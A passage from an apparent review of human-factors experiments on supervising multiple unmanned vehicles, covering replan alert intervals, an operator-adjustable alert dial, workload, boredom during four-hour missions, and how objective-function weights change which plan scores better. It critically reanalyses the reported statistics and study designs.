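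Across all 31 participants, frequent replanning was associated with high workload. The contrast with the consenters suggests that much of the overload occurred among participants who replanned at their own, faster pace. The consenters may simply have been quick enough to cope with alerts every 30 seconds, so the results don't show that such alerts are harmless to everyone who follows them. Their missions also had a moderate task load, and more targets or messages could have used up their spare time.

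### Frequent alerts under a higher task load

An experiment that Clare and Cummings published in 2011 gave operators much more to do. Thirty-one people each completed two ten-minute missions, one with alerts every 30 seconds and one with alerts every 45 seconds, again in varied order. They now had 20 targets to find. Compared with the 20-minute missions in Clare's experiment on planning interfaces, according to his doctoral thesis, these missions had twice as many targets in half the time, vehicles that moved five times as fast, and 71% more chat messages.

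Tasks other than replanning and creating search tasks took up about 45% of the operators' time, compared with roughly 10% to 30% in the 20-minute missions. An operator who wanted to stay below 70% utilization therefore had about 25% of the mission, or 150 seconds, left for reviewing plans and creating search tasks. Even if the operator created no search tasks, this allowed 7.5 seconds for each of 20 reviews with alerts every 30 seconds, or about 11.5 seconds for each of 13 reviews with alerts every 45 seconds.

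The results fit this calculation. Average utilization was above 70% for almost the whole mission when alerts came every 30 seconds, but only briefly at the start when they came every 45 seconds. The shorter interval made operators replan more often. They also created many more search tasks in the second half of these missions, which did not happen with the longer interval. Mission performance was not significantly better despite the extra work.

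Clare takes this as evidence that an operator's interventions become less effective when workload is too high, and later built this effect into a computer model of the operator. A tired or hurried person might accept a poor plan, or put a search task in an area that another vehicle is about to cover. Alternatively, the additional reviews may have been of little use because not much changes on the map between alerts. The shorter interval may also have left the vehicles less time to search, which would have offset some of the benefit of the additional search tasks.

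The experiment had too few conditions to distinguish these explanations. If overload is the cause, reducing the number of targets and messages while keeping the alerts at 30 seconds should make the operator's interventions more useful. Missions run by an obedient operator would show how the interval affected the faster vehicles. Results for individual operators would also help, because an average above 70% can include some people who were comfortable and others who were far beyond their limit.

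Operators worked harder with alerts every 30 seconds than with alerts every 45 seconds, but did not perform measurably better. If performance is about the same, a designer should normally choose the longer interval because it leaves the operator more time for a surprise, such as a vehicle failure, which these missions did not include. This applies whether or not overload explains why the shorter interval failed to help. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two intervals were equally good, and a comparison of 30 with 45 seconds is little evidence about much longer intervals.

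### When frequent replanning goes with good results

The case against frequent replanning is less clear in the 20-minute missions. These had no fixed alert interval, and operators were alerted whenever a new plan reached the improvement threshold. Clare grouped the 60 missions by how much of the map the vehicles had covered, and compared the best 11 with the worst 26. Operators in the best missions replanned more often, spent less time on each review and created more search tasks than those in the worst, but their utilization was not significantly higher.

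This conflicts with the earlier findings less than it may seem to. Someone who reviews ten plans in eight seconds each spends less total time on them than someone who reviews five plans in 20 seconds each. The lower task load probably also helped by leaving operators more room for additional reviews. The 2010 finding that frequent replanning is harmful may therefore apply mainly to operators who review slowly or have too much else to do.

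The comparison also raises the same doubt as the one between consenters and dissenters. Clare chose the two groups by their results and then looked for differences in behaviour, and he notes that correlation does not necessarily imply causation. Quick reviews may be a sign of skill, in which case telling slower operators to hurry would only make their reviews careless. Success can also lead to more replanning, because vehicles that search well may find targets sooner, giving the planner more reason to propose a new plan. When Clare instead grouped the missions by the number of targets found, he found no significant differences in operators' behaviour.

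### Selecting and training operators

Cummings and colleagues see uses for the 2010 results in choosing and training people to work with networks of unmanned vehicles. An employer might look for gaming experience if people who play video games cooperate better with the planner and get better results, and might ask about attitudes towards unmanned aircraft if negative ones are associated with poor performance.

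Neither trait seems a safe reason to reject an applicant. The evidence comes from a small group in which gaming, attitudes and military background overlapped, and nobody checked whether the same traits predicted performance in a new group. None of the consenters had military experience, yet the designers meant OPS-USERS for a soldier in the field, so the results, taken literally, would count against many of the people most likely to get the job. The value of gaming experience also seems to depend on the mission. In a later experiment with four-hour missions and very little to do, Hart found that gaming experience was associated with worse performance at destroying hostile targets. A trial mission resembling the work would probably be a better test of an applicant than a questionnaire about hobbies.

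Whether operators should be trained to wait for replan alerts depends on why the consenters did well. If keeping to the alerts saves attention and gives the vehicles time to carry out their tasks, the training should help. If the consenters were simply more skilled or motivated, it may achieve little. It could also do harm when an operator has a good reason to replan early, such as a message that a target of unknown allegiance is hostile. Researchers could test the training by randomly assigning operators to be trained either to wait for alerts or to replan as they see fit, then comparing their missions.

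In the meantime, two other skills would be safer to teach. Trainees could learn to recognize quickly what has changed between two plans, since shorter reviews reduce workload at any alert interval. They could also practise creating search tasks in areas the vehicles neglect, which is the most likely source of the consenters' advantage over the obedient operator. Probably few participants came close to their best at either skill after half an hour of practice.

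Designers can also adapt the alerts to the operator. Because so many participants had ignored the set intervals, Clare and colleagues gave operators the Replan Interval Dial in their next experiment.

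## Experiments in which operators set the alert interval

The researchers used the Replan Interval Dial to find out whether operators prefer a particular alert interval, and whether choosing it themselves affects their workload and the mission. Maere, Clare and Cummings presented the first results in 2010 in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, and Clare and colleagues published the full account in 2012.

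Twenty-nine people each completed three 15-minute missions in OPS-USERS. The alert interval started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds, with each value used in one mission and the order varied between participants. They could then use a dial to choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds, as often as they liked, or switch the alerts off. The lowest settings probably made little difference, because the planner typically needed about ten seconds to find a better plan. As before, they could also open the Schedule Comparison Tool without waiting for an alert.

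All the participants had used the test bed before, but without the dial. Sixteen had taken part in an earlier experiment at least a month before, and the other 13 practised for 30 minutes immediately beforehand. About a third had some military experience, if only as cadets.

### How often operators turned the dial

Operators turned the dial in 54 of the 87 missions. Two of the 29 operators never used it, nine used it in one mission, nine in two and nine in all three. In the missions where they used it, they changed the setting 2.4 times on average, or roughly once every six minutes.

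Operators were most likely to change the alert interval when it started at 120 seconds. Twenty-one did so, compared with 17 when it started at 30 seconds and 16 at 45 seconds. Clare and colleagues take this as further evidence that operators generally can't wait two minutes between reviews, possibly because of boredom.

Few operators wanted to do without alerts. Operators switched them off during ten missions but ended only four with them off. Two people accounted for those four missions, and one of them ended every mission that way. This is a little surprising, since at least a third of the participants in the fixed-interval experiment had ignored the set intervals. People may like to know that a new plan is available even if they don't intend to look at it yet. Ignoring a flashing button is also easier than finding the setting that stops it.

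### The time-weighted average interval

An operator who turns the dial has no single alert interval for the mission, so Clare and colleagues calculated a time-weighted average:

average interval = (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₙtₙ) ÷ T

Each p is an interval the operator chose, the matching t is how long that setting lasted, and T is the length of the mission, here 900 seconds. Suppose an operator leaves the dial at 30 seconds for the first 300 seconds and then turns it to 90 for the remaining 600:

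(30 × 300 + 90 × 600) ÷ 900 = 70 seconds

This average does not give the number of alerts. The operator in the example receives ten alerts in the first 300 seconds and six or seven in the rest of the mission. To count the alerts, one has to divide each period by its own interval and add up the results. Three operators with the same average can have very different missions:

| Dial settings | Time-weighted average | Alerts in 15 minutes |
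|---|---|---|
| 70 seconds throughout | 70 seconds | About 13 |
| 30 seconds for 300 seconds, then 90 for 600 | 70 seconds | About 17 |
| 10 seconds for 450 seconds, then 130 for 450 | 70 seconds | About 48 |

Whenever operators change the alert interval during a mission, dividing the mission's length by the time-weighted average interval underestimates the number of alerts, because short intervals produce many alerts but add little to the average. The average therefore summarizes the intervals operators chose reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how often the system interrupted them.

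The alert interval is also undefined for a period without alerts. The researchers left out the ten missions in which an operator switched alerts off, which excluded some of the operators who wanted the fewest alerts. The averages therefore probably overstate how much operators wanted alerts.

### The framing effect

The intervals that operators chose stayed close to the starting ones, which Clare and colleagues call a framing effect:

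| | Start at 30 seconds | Start at 45 seconds | Start at 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted interval, median | 30 | 45 | 93 |
| Time-weighted interval, mean | 65 | 70 | 102 |
| Final setting, median | 30 | 45 | 69 |
| Final setting, mean | 71 | 81 | 94 |

The starting interval had a significant effect on the time-weighted interval (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand experiments). Part of this effect comes from the formula itself, because the average includes the time before the operator first turns the dial. If an operator always wants alerts every 60 seconds but doesn't set the dial until five minutes in, the average is 50 seconds in a mission that started at 30 and 80 seconds in one that started at 120.

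The final settings avoid this problem. They also depended on the starting interval, though less clearly (p = 0.041), but they include operators who never turned the dial and so ended where they started. Of the 29 operators, 12 left the dial alone when it started at 30 seconds, 13 when it started at 45 and 8 when it started at 120. This is largely why two of the medians match the starting values exactly.

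Subtracting these people from the reported means leaves the operators who turned the dial and still had alerts at the end. Their final intervals averaged about 105 seconds after a 30-second start, 112 after a 45-second start and 83 after a 120-second start. These averages show no sign that these operators stayed close to the starting value. A few very long settings may have raised the averages, and people who change a 120-second interval are likely to be those who want a shorter one. Still, the framing effect seems to come mostly from operators who did not turn the dial.

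In psychology, "framing effect" usually means that people choose differently when the same options are described differently, for example as lives saved instead of lives lost. de Souza, Chanel and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory*, built this kind of framing into an experiment on a mission shared by a person and robots. In the dial experiment, however, the starting intervals were different settings, not different descriptions of the same setting. Psychologists would usually call it a default effect if people left the setting as it was, and anchoring if they changed it but not far enough.

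Designers could remove a default effect by requiring operators to choose an interval before the mission, but anchoring might remain if the screen showed a suggested value.

### Operators replanned at their own pace

The starting alert interval had no significant effect on the average actual replanning interval (p = 0.466). Operators reviewed plans about as often when the alert interval started at 120 seconds as when it started at 30 seconds, even though many received far fewer alerts with the 120-second start.

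The starting interval affected how much operators' actual replanning intervals varied. The standard deviation was 6.5 seconds when the starting interval was 30 seconds, 9.5 when it was 45 seconds and 13 when it was 120 seconds. Clare and colleagues conclude that frequent alerts led nearly all operators to replan rapidly, while a longer starting interval allowed both rapid and infrequent replanning. With fewer alerts, operators had to decide for themselves when to review a plan, and they probably had different habits.

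Clare and colleagues also write that the intervals operators set "aligned closely" with how often they replanned, and that the dial made people more likely to follow the alerts. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.325 between the time-weighted interval and the actual replanning interval. This correlation is modest. Squared, it implies that the settings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in how operators ranked by replanning interval.

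The spread of the intervals also indicates that operators who set long alert intervals often replanned between alerts. Time-weighted dial settings had standard deviations of 56 to 68 seconds, several times those of the actual replanning intervals. If operators had reviewed a plan once per alert, the settings and the replanning intervals would have varied by similar amounts.

To find out whether people followed the alerts more often with the dial, the researchers would have to count how many alerts led to a review within, say, ten seconds, and compare this with a group whose interval was fixed. A correlation between the interval people set and the time between their replans can't replace that count. If one person set the dial to 90 seconds and replanned every 35 seconds, and another set it to 40 and replanned every 25, the correlation would be positive even though neither followed the alerts.

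### Mission results and workload

Missions that started with alerts every 30 seconds had the worst results on two measures, but several others showed no significant difference:

| Measure | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | Fewest after a 30-second start | < 0.001 |
| Time that targets were tracked | Least after a 30-second start | < 0.001 |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Most after a 45-second start | < 0.001 |
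| Area covered | No significant difference | 0.214 |
| Utilization | No significant difference | 0.318 |
| Self-rated workload | No significant difference | 0.931 |
| Self-rated confidence | No significant difference | 0.838 |

The significant differences were large. The starting interval accounted for about 21% of the variation in mission ranks for both targets found and tracking, and about 31% for hostile targets destroyed. These ranks come from the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the missions from best to worst and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher.

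Clare and colleagues conclude that starting with a 45-second interval gave the best overall performance. That conclusion rests on the number of hostile targets destroyed, since 45 and 120 seconds shared the better results for finding and tracking targets. The choice between 45 and 120 seconds therefore depends on how much a commander values destroying targets, and on whether the advantage at 45 seconds could be replicated. The evidence against starting at 30 seconds is broader and is consistent with the earlier finding that frequent alerts are associated with poor results.

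The intervals that operators chose did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. This makes it harder to explain why the starting interval mattered so much, and the experiment did not identify an interval that operators should choose.

### Whether more replanning destroys more targets

Maere and colleagues write in the 2010 abstract that operators favoured particular replan intervals whatever interval they started with, whereas the 2012 article emphasizes how the starting interval influenced operators' choices. Both can be true if the 2010 sentence refers to how often operators actually replanned, which on average hardly depended on the starting interval, and the 2012 finding refers to the intervals they set on the dial.

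The abstract also reports that more replanning "caused the system to destroy more targets" but made it worse at tracking them, a result that the 2012 article does not repeat. This result is consistent with the lack of a correlation between the dial settings and performance, because operators with similar settings could replan at very different rates.

Replanning could plausibly have both effects. An operator who replans often can send the armed aircraft after a hostile target sooner. But each new task also takes up vehicle time that might have gone to revisiting known targets, so the vehicles may lose track of some of them.

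However, the researchers did not decide how often anyone replanned, so "caused" is too strong. Finding many targets could explain the whole pattern. An operator whose vehicles find eight targets rather than four has more reasons to replan, more hostile targets to destroy and more targets to track with the same four vehicles. The vehicles may then track each target for a smaller share of the time, even if the additional replanning does no harm. Comparing only missions in which the vehicles had found equal numbers of targets by a given minute would reduce this problem.

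### Why the starting interval might have affected results

It is not obvious why starting at 30 seconds should have made operators' missions worse. For the fixed-interval missions, Cummings and colleagues suggested that vehicles have more time to search when plans change less often. That explanation does not fit well here, because neither the average replanning interval nor the area covered differed significantly.

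The alerts may do harm even when operators ignore them. An operator who leaves the dial at 30 seconds sees the button flash 30 times in 15 minutes, compared with seven times at 120 seconds, and each flash takes a little attention from the map. If so, operators who chose longer intervals should have done better, but the researchers found no measurable improvement. However, they tested this with the time-weighted average interval, which is a poor guide to the number of alerts. Counting the alerts would be a fairer test.

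Timing is another possible explanation. Every mission began at the starting interval, with all the targets still hidden. An operator who reviews many plans in the first five minutes and few in the last ten can have the same average replanning interval as one who does the opposite. Early interruptions may do more harm, because a target found late leaves less time to track or destroy it. The researchers could check this by comparing missions minute by minute, since the system recorded every action.

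The missions may also have differed in difficulty. Each participant faced three scenarios that the researchers considered similarly difficult, but Clare and colleagues do not report how they paired the scenarios with the starting intervals. If every mission with a 45-second start used the same scenario, and its hostile targets moved along routes that were easy to search, that alone could have led to better results in those missions. Varying the order of the missions would not solve this problem, because each interval would still be paired with the same scenario.

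A difference between scenarios would fit the odd finding that performance varied strongly with the starting interval but hardly at all with how operators used the dial. However, frequent alerts also led to poor results in the fixed-interval experiment, which makes a real effect of the interval more likely, provided that the researchers did not pair the same scenarios with the same intervals there. Using each scenario equally often with each starting interval would show whether the scenario or the interval was responsible.

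### Whether operators regulated their own workload

Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used the dial to moderate their workload. They reason that frequent alerts raised workload when intervals were fixed, but that neither utilization nor self-rated workload depended on the starting interval when operators could change it.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for this, and the choice of test makes it weaker. The Kruskal-Wallis test is meant for independent groups, but the same 29 people completed all three kinds of mission. Treating their missions as independent can hide a difference between intervals, as with the consenters' missions. The Friedman test would have ranked each person's three missions against one another.

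Counting each person's three missions as if they came from three people matters less for the performance results, which were significant anyway. It has the opposite effect in comparisons between groups, where it makes differences look more certain than they are. Participants who had taken part in an earlier experiment covered slightly more area (p = 0.052) and had slightly higher utilization (p = 0.061) than those who had just been trained. Even with their certainty overstated, neither difference meets the researchers' own standard of 0.05.

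The self-ratings are also coarse. Operators rated their workload from 1 to 5 after each mission, and the most common answer was 3 at every starting interval.

The other half of the argument relies on comparing two experiments that differed in other ways besides the dial. The missions with the dial lasted 15 minutes instead of ten, and more than half of their operators had taken part in a previous experiment. No group completed these missions with fixed intervals, so nobody knows whether frequent alerts would have raised workload in them. The nine consenters in the fixed-interval experiment, who had no dial, also showed no significant difference in utilization between intervals.

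Workload may also have been similar simply because operators replanned about equally often whatever the starting interval. Utilization includes the time they spend reviewing plans, so it would have been similar even if the dial had done nothing. Operators may well have regulated their workload by deciding when to open the Schedule Comparison Tool rather than by setting the dial, but they could already do that in the earlier experiment.

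Clare and colleagues point out that the average setting rose above the starting interval when that was 30 or 45 seconds and fell below it when it was 120. They interpret this as operators reducing their workload when alerts were frequent and increasing it when alerts were rare. But an operator who starts at 30 seconds can shorten the interval by at most 29 seconds and lengthen it by up to 330, so the average would rise even if people chose settings at random. The median setting stayed at the starting interval when that was 30 or 45 seconds.

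Operators who were self-regulating would lengthen the interval when targets and messages piled up and shorten it when things were quiet. The recorded actions could show this pattern, but averages for a whole mission can't. Participants averaged about 1.5 changes per mission, so most seem to have used the dial to find a comfortable setting, if they used it at all, rather than to respond to each change in their workload.

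A better experiment would include two control groups without a dial. One would keep the same starting intervals throughout. In the other, each person would receive alerts at the same times as someone who had a dial. If people with the dial did better than this matched group, the benefit would have to come from being in control, because the alerts would be the same. If they did better than only the fixed-interval group, the benefit would come from the intervals they chose.

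### Whether operators can choose a good interval

Operators may like adjusting alerts themselves, but Meyer and Sheridan (2017) conclude in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users often cannot identify the best settings. They analysed when people can set an alerting threshold correctly and found two obstacles. The right setting is hard to work out, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and the information needed to choose it is hard to collect.

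Their analysis concerns thresholds, but both obstacles plausibly apply to alert intervals. Operators notice every unnecessary interruption, but they are much more likely to overlook a target that escapes because they approved a plan a minute late. A hidden target that the vehicles never find never appears on the map. This could lead people to choose longer intervals than the mission needs.

Learning from results is also slow, because comparing one mission at each interval would often lead an operator to the wrong conclusion or none. Suppose that the vehicles find each of ten targets with a probability of 50% at one interval and 60% at another. If an operator tried each interval for one mission, the vehicles would find more targets at the better interval only about 59% of the time. They would find the same number 16% of the time and more at the worse interval 25% of the time.

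The researchers can average over many missions, so they are better placed than operators to choose the starting interval. That interval deserves careful testing because so many operators leave it unchanged. Operators may still know things that an average does not reflect, such as a sudden rush of messages, which is a good reason to let them change the interval. Clare and colleagues recommend allowing this in future systems, although they acknowledge that it did not improve performance overall. However, the experiment had no group with fixed intervals, so it could not have shown whether it did.

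### Adjustable intervals, adjustable autonomy and adaptive automation

Clare and colleagues distinguish choosing an alert interval from choosing how much the automation does. In adjustable autonomy, the operator changes how much the automation may do by itself, for example by allowing a planner to approve its own plans for the next five minutes. In adaptive automation, the computer makes these changes, usually to keep the operator from becoming overloaded or bored.

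| | Who makes the change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable alert interval | The operator | How often an alert prompts a review |
| Adjustable autonomy | The operator | What the automation may do by itself |
| Adaptive automation | The computer | What the automation may do by itself |

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser studied adaptive automation in a simulated high-workload reconnaissance mission. One person identified targets for the aircraft, planned routes for the ground vehicles, handled communications and watched for changes. In such a mission, software might take over identifying targets when the operator starts to miss changes, and hand the task back once the operator has caught up.

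The Replan Interval Dial does not transfer any work in this way. An overloaded operator who turns the dial to 360 seconds gets fewer interruptions, but new tasks still wait for approval. Adjustable autonomy could avoid the delay by letting the planner act alone, but this would remove the human check just when the operator is too busy to notice a mistake.

A computer could also adjust the alert interval without giving the planner any more authority. It might delay a replan alert by a few seconds while the operator examines a sensor image. This would spare the operator the work of managing the dial. Clare and colleagues say that work may have hidden drawbacks, and their measure of utilization does not include it.

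## Long missions with little to do

The missions described so far lasted 20 minutes at most, and many kept operators busy. Crews of today's unmanned aircraft often have too little to do. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, a Predator operator's shift can last 12 hours, most of it spent watching and waiting. In an earlier study that Hart cites, 92% of Predator pilots reported moderate to total boredom.

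Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long period. It tends to decline with time, and psychologists disagree about why. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two explanations. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, so operators at real workstations might be less affected. Warm and colleagues think that automation makes the decline more likely, however good the display, because people monitor the system instead of controlling it.

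Hart used OPS-USERS to test missions with very little to do. Each participant supervised four vehicles for four hours, with replan alerts every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The vehicles moved at a tenth of the speed used in the ten-minute missions and took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets. To prevent anyone from finding them all early and having nothing left to do, the software made one available each hour, without participants knowing.

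Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures spoiled the data of nine. The remaining 30 were 19 to 32 years old, and 43% had military experience. They sat three to a room, each running a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines, their own phones and books, and a second screen with internet access. Each received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues later published the results in a journal article, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013).

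### Where the operators' attention went

The researchers filmed the sessions and classified each operator's attention at every moment as directed, divided or distracted. Directed attention meant the operator was only watching or using the interface. Divided attention meant they were watching it while doing something else, such as eating, stretching or talking. Distracted operators were paying no attention to the interface, for example because they were reading, asleep or talking with their back to the screen.

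Three raters agreed completely on the five videos that they all coded, so the coding rules were clear. But the raters coded what people appeared to be doing, so someone who stared at the map while thinking about something else counted as directed, and someone who yawned during a careful search counted as divided. A single camera also covered all three people in the room, which Hart lists as a source of error.

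On average, operators spent 34% of the mission in directed attention, 22% in divided attention and 44% distracted. The distracted time came to about an hour and three quarters, mostly spent on phones, email, books or homework. Operators varied widely, with one distracted for 7% of the time and another for 79%.

Directed attention fell by 13 percentage points between the first hour and the second and by another seven in the third, then did not change significantly. Hart treats this as a decline in vigilance, although most vigilance research measures how many events people miss or how slowly they react. Mastracchio and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts "generally decreased" over the four hours, which suggests that people got faster while they watched less, perhaps because they had learned what each prompt required.

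### Work that nobody asked for

Hart separated required utilization, the time spent on work that the system prompted, from self-imposed utilization, such as additional search tasks and unprompted replanning. The alert interval affected the required part, but much less than the researchers had planned:

| Alert interval | Alerts in four hours | Total utilization intended | Required utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
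| 10 minutes | About 24 | 15% | 2.41% |
| 20 minutes | About 12 | 10% | 1.69% |
| 30 minutes | About 8 | 5% | 1.58% |

Total utilization averaged 11.4% and did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.935). Operators did about 27 minutes of work in the four-hour mission, which required only about four and a half. Hart concludes that people tend towards a common level of activity and crave at least a moderate workload. This would fit the earlier experiments, in which consenters replanned early when alerts came every 120 seconds and many operators used the dial to shorten that interval.

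There is strong evidence that people do more than the system requires, but weaker evidence that they work at a common level. Individual utilization ranged from about 5% to 18%, so only the group averages were similar. Those averages would have been similar even if nobody had adjusted to the alerts, because required utilization differed between the groups by less than one percentage point, which is hard to detect when individuals vary this much.

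Most of the additional work was searching and replanning. Each operator created about 180 search tasks without being prompted and opened the Schedule Comparison Tool about 190 more times than the alerts required. Including the prompted reviews, operators replanned roughly every 70 seconds, in missions where alerts came 10 to 30 minutes apart. Searching and replanning were very closely correlated (0.914), probably because operators have to replan to send new search tasks to the vehicles.

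Boredom is a plausible reason for all this activity, but participants were also competing for a prize, and search tasks can make up for the planner's limited view of the map. "Required" covers only the tasks the system prompted, and operators may need to do more than that to get a good result.

### Better searching, worse tracking

Operators who did more found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles were worse at keeping track of them. Hart fitted a separate statistical model to each measure. The table shows what the models predict for an operator whose utilization rises from 10% to 15%, with everything else equal:

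| Measure | Average | Predicted change | Variation the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target finding score (0 is best, 4 is worst) | 0.43 | 0.21 better | 25% |
| Hostile destruction score (0 is best, 2 is worst) | 0.88 | 0.45 better | 33% |
| Time that found targets were tracked | 97% | 3 percentage points worse | 19% |

The scores for finding and destroying combine speed and number. The model for tracking also includes directed attention:

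share of time tracked = 0.998 − 0.637 × utilization + 0.131 × directed attention

Tracking was therefore associated positively with watching and negatively with intervening. By this formula, an operator who raised utilization by five percentage points would need about 24 more points of directed attention to offset the effect. Hart's explanation is that frequent intervention delays the planner's tracking assignments, whereas a watchful operator can help when a target is about to be lost. Search tasks also compete with tracking for the three unarmed vehicles, since the armed one does neither. In addition, a target found in the first hour can be lost at any time in the remaining three.

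These are correlations among fewer than 30 people, and motivation or early finds could explain them, as in the earlier experiments. The tracking result is the least certain, because most operators scored close to 100% and the data failed tests of two of the model's assumptions. Still, the loss in tracking was small, so if the models are roughly right, the additional activity probably helped more than it hurt on a mission to find and destroy targets.

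Busier operators also gave less accurate answers to the command centre's questions, which Hart used to measure situation awareness. Overload in the ordinary sense does not explain this, because their utilization was only 11%. Hart cites Young and Stanton's theory that mental capacity shrinks when people have little to do. A simpler possibility is that operators absorbed in placing search tasks treated the questions as a nuisance.

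Operators with higher required utilization also reacted more slowly to questions and to requests for search tasks. Hart sees this as another sign of reduced capacity, but part of the relationship may come from how utilization is measured. Required utilization includes the time operators spend on each prompted task, so someone who is slow at everything will have higher utilization and longer reaction times.

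### How the best operators stayed engaged

The winner was a 19-year-old student who did not play video games and had no military experience. She spent 75% of the mission in directed attention and 12% distracted, and hardly anyone in the room spoke. Her utilization was 15.2%, although the mission required 1.6%.

The man who came second scored almost as well in a different way. He spent about two hours in a heated political debate with another participant, but turned back to his mission every 86 seconds on average. He was distracted for 37% of the time according to Hart, and almost a third according to Mastracchio and colleagues. Whenever he turned to his mission, his debating partner turned to a project on her own laptop instead of hers, and she was not among the top eight.

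Two others in the top eight were distracted for about 70% of the mission. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. MIT News goes further and reports that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment does not support that claim, because it had no comparison group without access to distractions. The top eight were distracted 41% of the time, close to the average of 44% for all participants. Their results show that a good operator could look away and still perform well on this mission, which had slow vehicles and four targets.

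The second-best operator's habit inspired a follow-up experiment. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, played chimes through headphones at varying rates to prompt people to return to the mission. Nine students each completed two four-hour missions, one with the chimes and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to performance, and some participants found them confusing because they were already watching the screen.

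These students hardly needed prompting, since they were distracted only 12% of the time and most scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom. Only the most distracted student turned his attention to the mission more when there were more chimes. He scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues take this as a sign that chimes can help distracted operators. But his own score was lower with the chimes than without them, and the session with chimes was his first, so his case proves little either way.

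The students' results did match one of Hart's findings, that operators do more work than the mission requires. Their utilization averaged 14.6%, about seven times the required 2.1%. People seem to make work for themselves in these missions even when they are not especially prone to boredom, but how distracted they get varies greatly between groups.

### Comparison with the ten-minute missions

To see whether a low task load harms performance, Hart compared the four-hour missions with the ten-minute missions that had alerts every 45 seconds. The long missions produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of their 30 operators destroyed every hostile target, and five destroyed none. In the ten-minute missions, every operator destroyed at least one hostile target but nobody destroyed them all.

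It is tempting to conclude that boredom brings out the best in some people and the worst in others. However, a long mission had at most two hostile targets and a short one had five, and extreme results are more likely with two. Suppose that every operator has the same 60% chance of destroying each target:

| | Destroys all | Destroys none |
|---|---|---|
| Two hostile targets | 36% | 16% |
| Five hostile targets | 8% | 1% |

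The top row is very close to the long-mission results, even though this calculation assumes no differences between people. The wider spread may therefore have come mostly from the number of targets.

The missions also differed in length, vehicle speed, the timing of targets, and whether operators had company and entertainment in the room. The slower vehicles matter most for judging boredom, because a minute of inattention takes up a tenth of a ten-minute mission but has very little effect when a vehicle needs almost an hour to cross the map.

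Hart concludes that performance in this kind of supervision does not decline at low workload as the Yerkes-Dodson idea predicts. The experiment can't settle that because the three groups ended up equally busy, as Hart acknowledges when discussing utilization. Within the long missions, the operators who did the least tended to do worst at the search and destroy tasks, which is consistent with the Yerkes-Dodson idea. It is safer to conclude that many people can do well on a mission with a very low task load, at least when they are free to add work of their own.

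### When a rare alert arrives

Alerting operators every 30 minutes instead of every 10 reduced the required work by only about two minutes in four hours. Operators spent far more time than that on searches and reviews they chose to do.

If replan alerts come at moments unrelated to what the operator is doing, an operator who is distracted 44% of the time will be looking elsewhere for three or four of the eight alerts in a mission with 30-minute intervals. Yet participants clicked the replan button an average of 8.6 seconds after an alert, and the slowest person averaged 27 seconds. The sound probably helped, as did the habit of replanning every minute or so anyway. But a quick click does not show that the operator understood the situation, and an average can hide one alert that went unanswered for minutes.

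Rare events may be harder to handle when they require more than a click. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu had 36 people without nuclear experience monitor a simulated nuclear reactor for up to four hours. A single alarm came after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and participants had to follow a written procedure to clear it. Half of them could use phones, books and the internet. Eight of these 18 cleared the alarm, compared with 14 of the 18 without access. Because the researchers decided who had access, this is better evidence that distractions hurt performance than Hart's comparison of top performers is that they help.

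Success also fell with waiting time, from 92% after 1.5 hours to 58% after 2.5 and 33% after 3.5. Some of this decline occurred because the session ended at four hours, which left less time for those who had waited longer. The last group had only 30 minutes for a job that took successful participants 51 minutes on average, and the middle group had an hour less than the first. The share of time people had spent watching the reactor beforehand did not predict how well they dealt with the alarm, so a person who looks attentive is not necessarily ready to act.

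How difficult it is to respond may explain why distraction seemed harmless in one experiment and harmful in the other. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, an MIT dissertation, compared a model of attention with data from several such experiments and found that reduced attention hurt performance more when the task was difficult. Approving a plan for slow vehicles is fairly easy, and a late approval does little harm. With fast vehicles, or a plan the operator must study before judging, the same lapse could cause the operator to lose a target.

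## Experiments on trust and on changing the planner's goals

Reviewing a plan is harder when the operator disagrees with the planner's priorities. In the 2010 fixed-interval experiment, the planner frustrated about 35% of participants, and Clare quotes some of them in his master's thesis. One complained that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do", and another said that what they wanted the aircraft to do clashed with the algorithm's decisions. Others did not understand what the planner was doing, and a few asked for a way to change how it worked.

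Clare and his colleagues then tested two possible remedies. They let operators change the planner's goals, and later tried to adjust how much operators trusted the planner.

### How the weights decide which plan is better

Because the objective function is a weighted sum, changing the weights can change which plan scores higher. Take two made-up plans. Plan A would search 80% of the map and track 40% of the known targets. Plan B would search 50% of the map and track 90% of the targets. If a goal has a weight of 1 when the operator selects it and 0.05 otherwise, the scores are:

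| Selected goals | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Tracking | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Both | 1.20 | 1.40 |

With searching selected, for example, plan A scores (1 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.82. Plan A is better than plan B if only searching matters, but worse if tracking matters as well. An operator who cares about tracking will therefore find it strange when a planner whose weights favour searching proposes plan A.

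The weights also affect replan alerts. While the vehicles follow plan A and searching is the only selected goal, plan B cannot trigger an alert because it scores lower. Once the operator selects tracking instead, plan B scores more than twice as high as plan A, far above the 5% improvement threshold for an alert.

### Letting operators choose the goals

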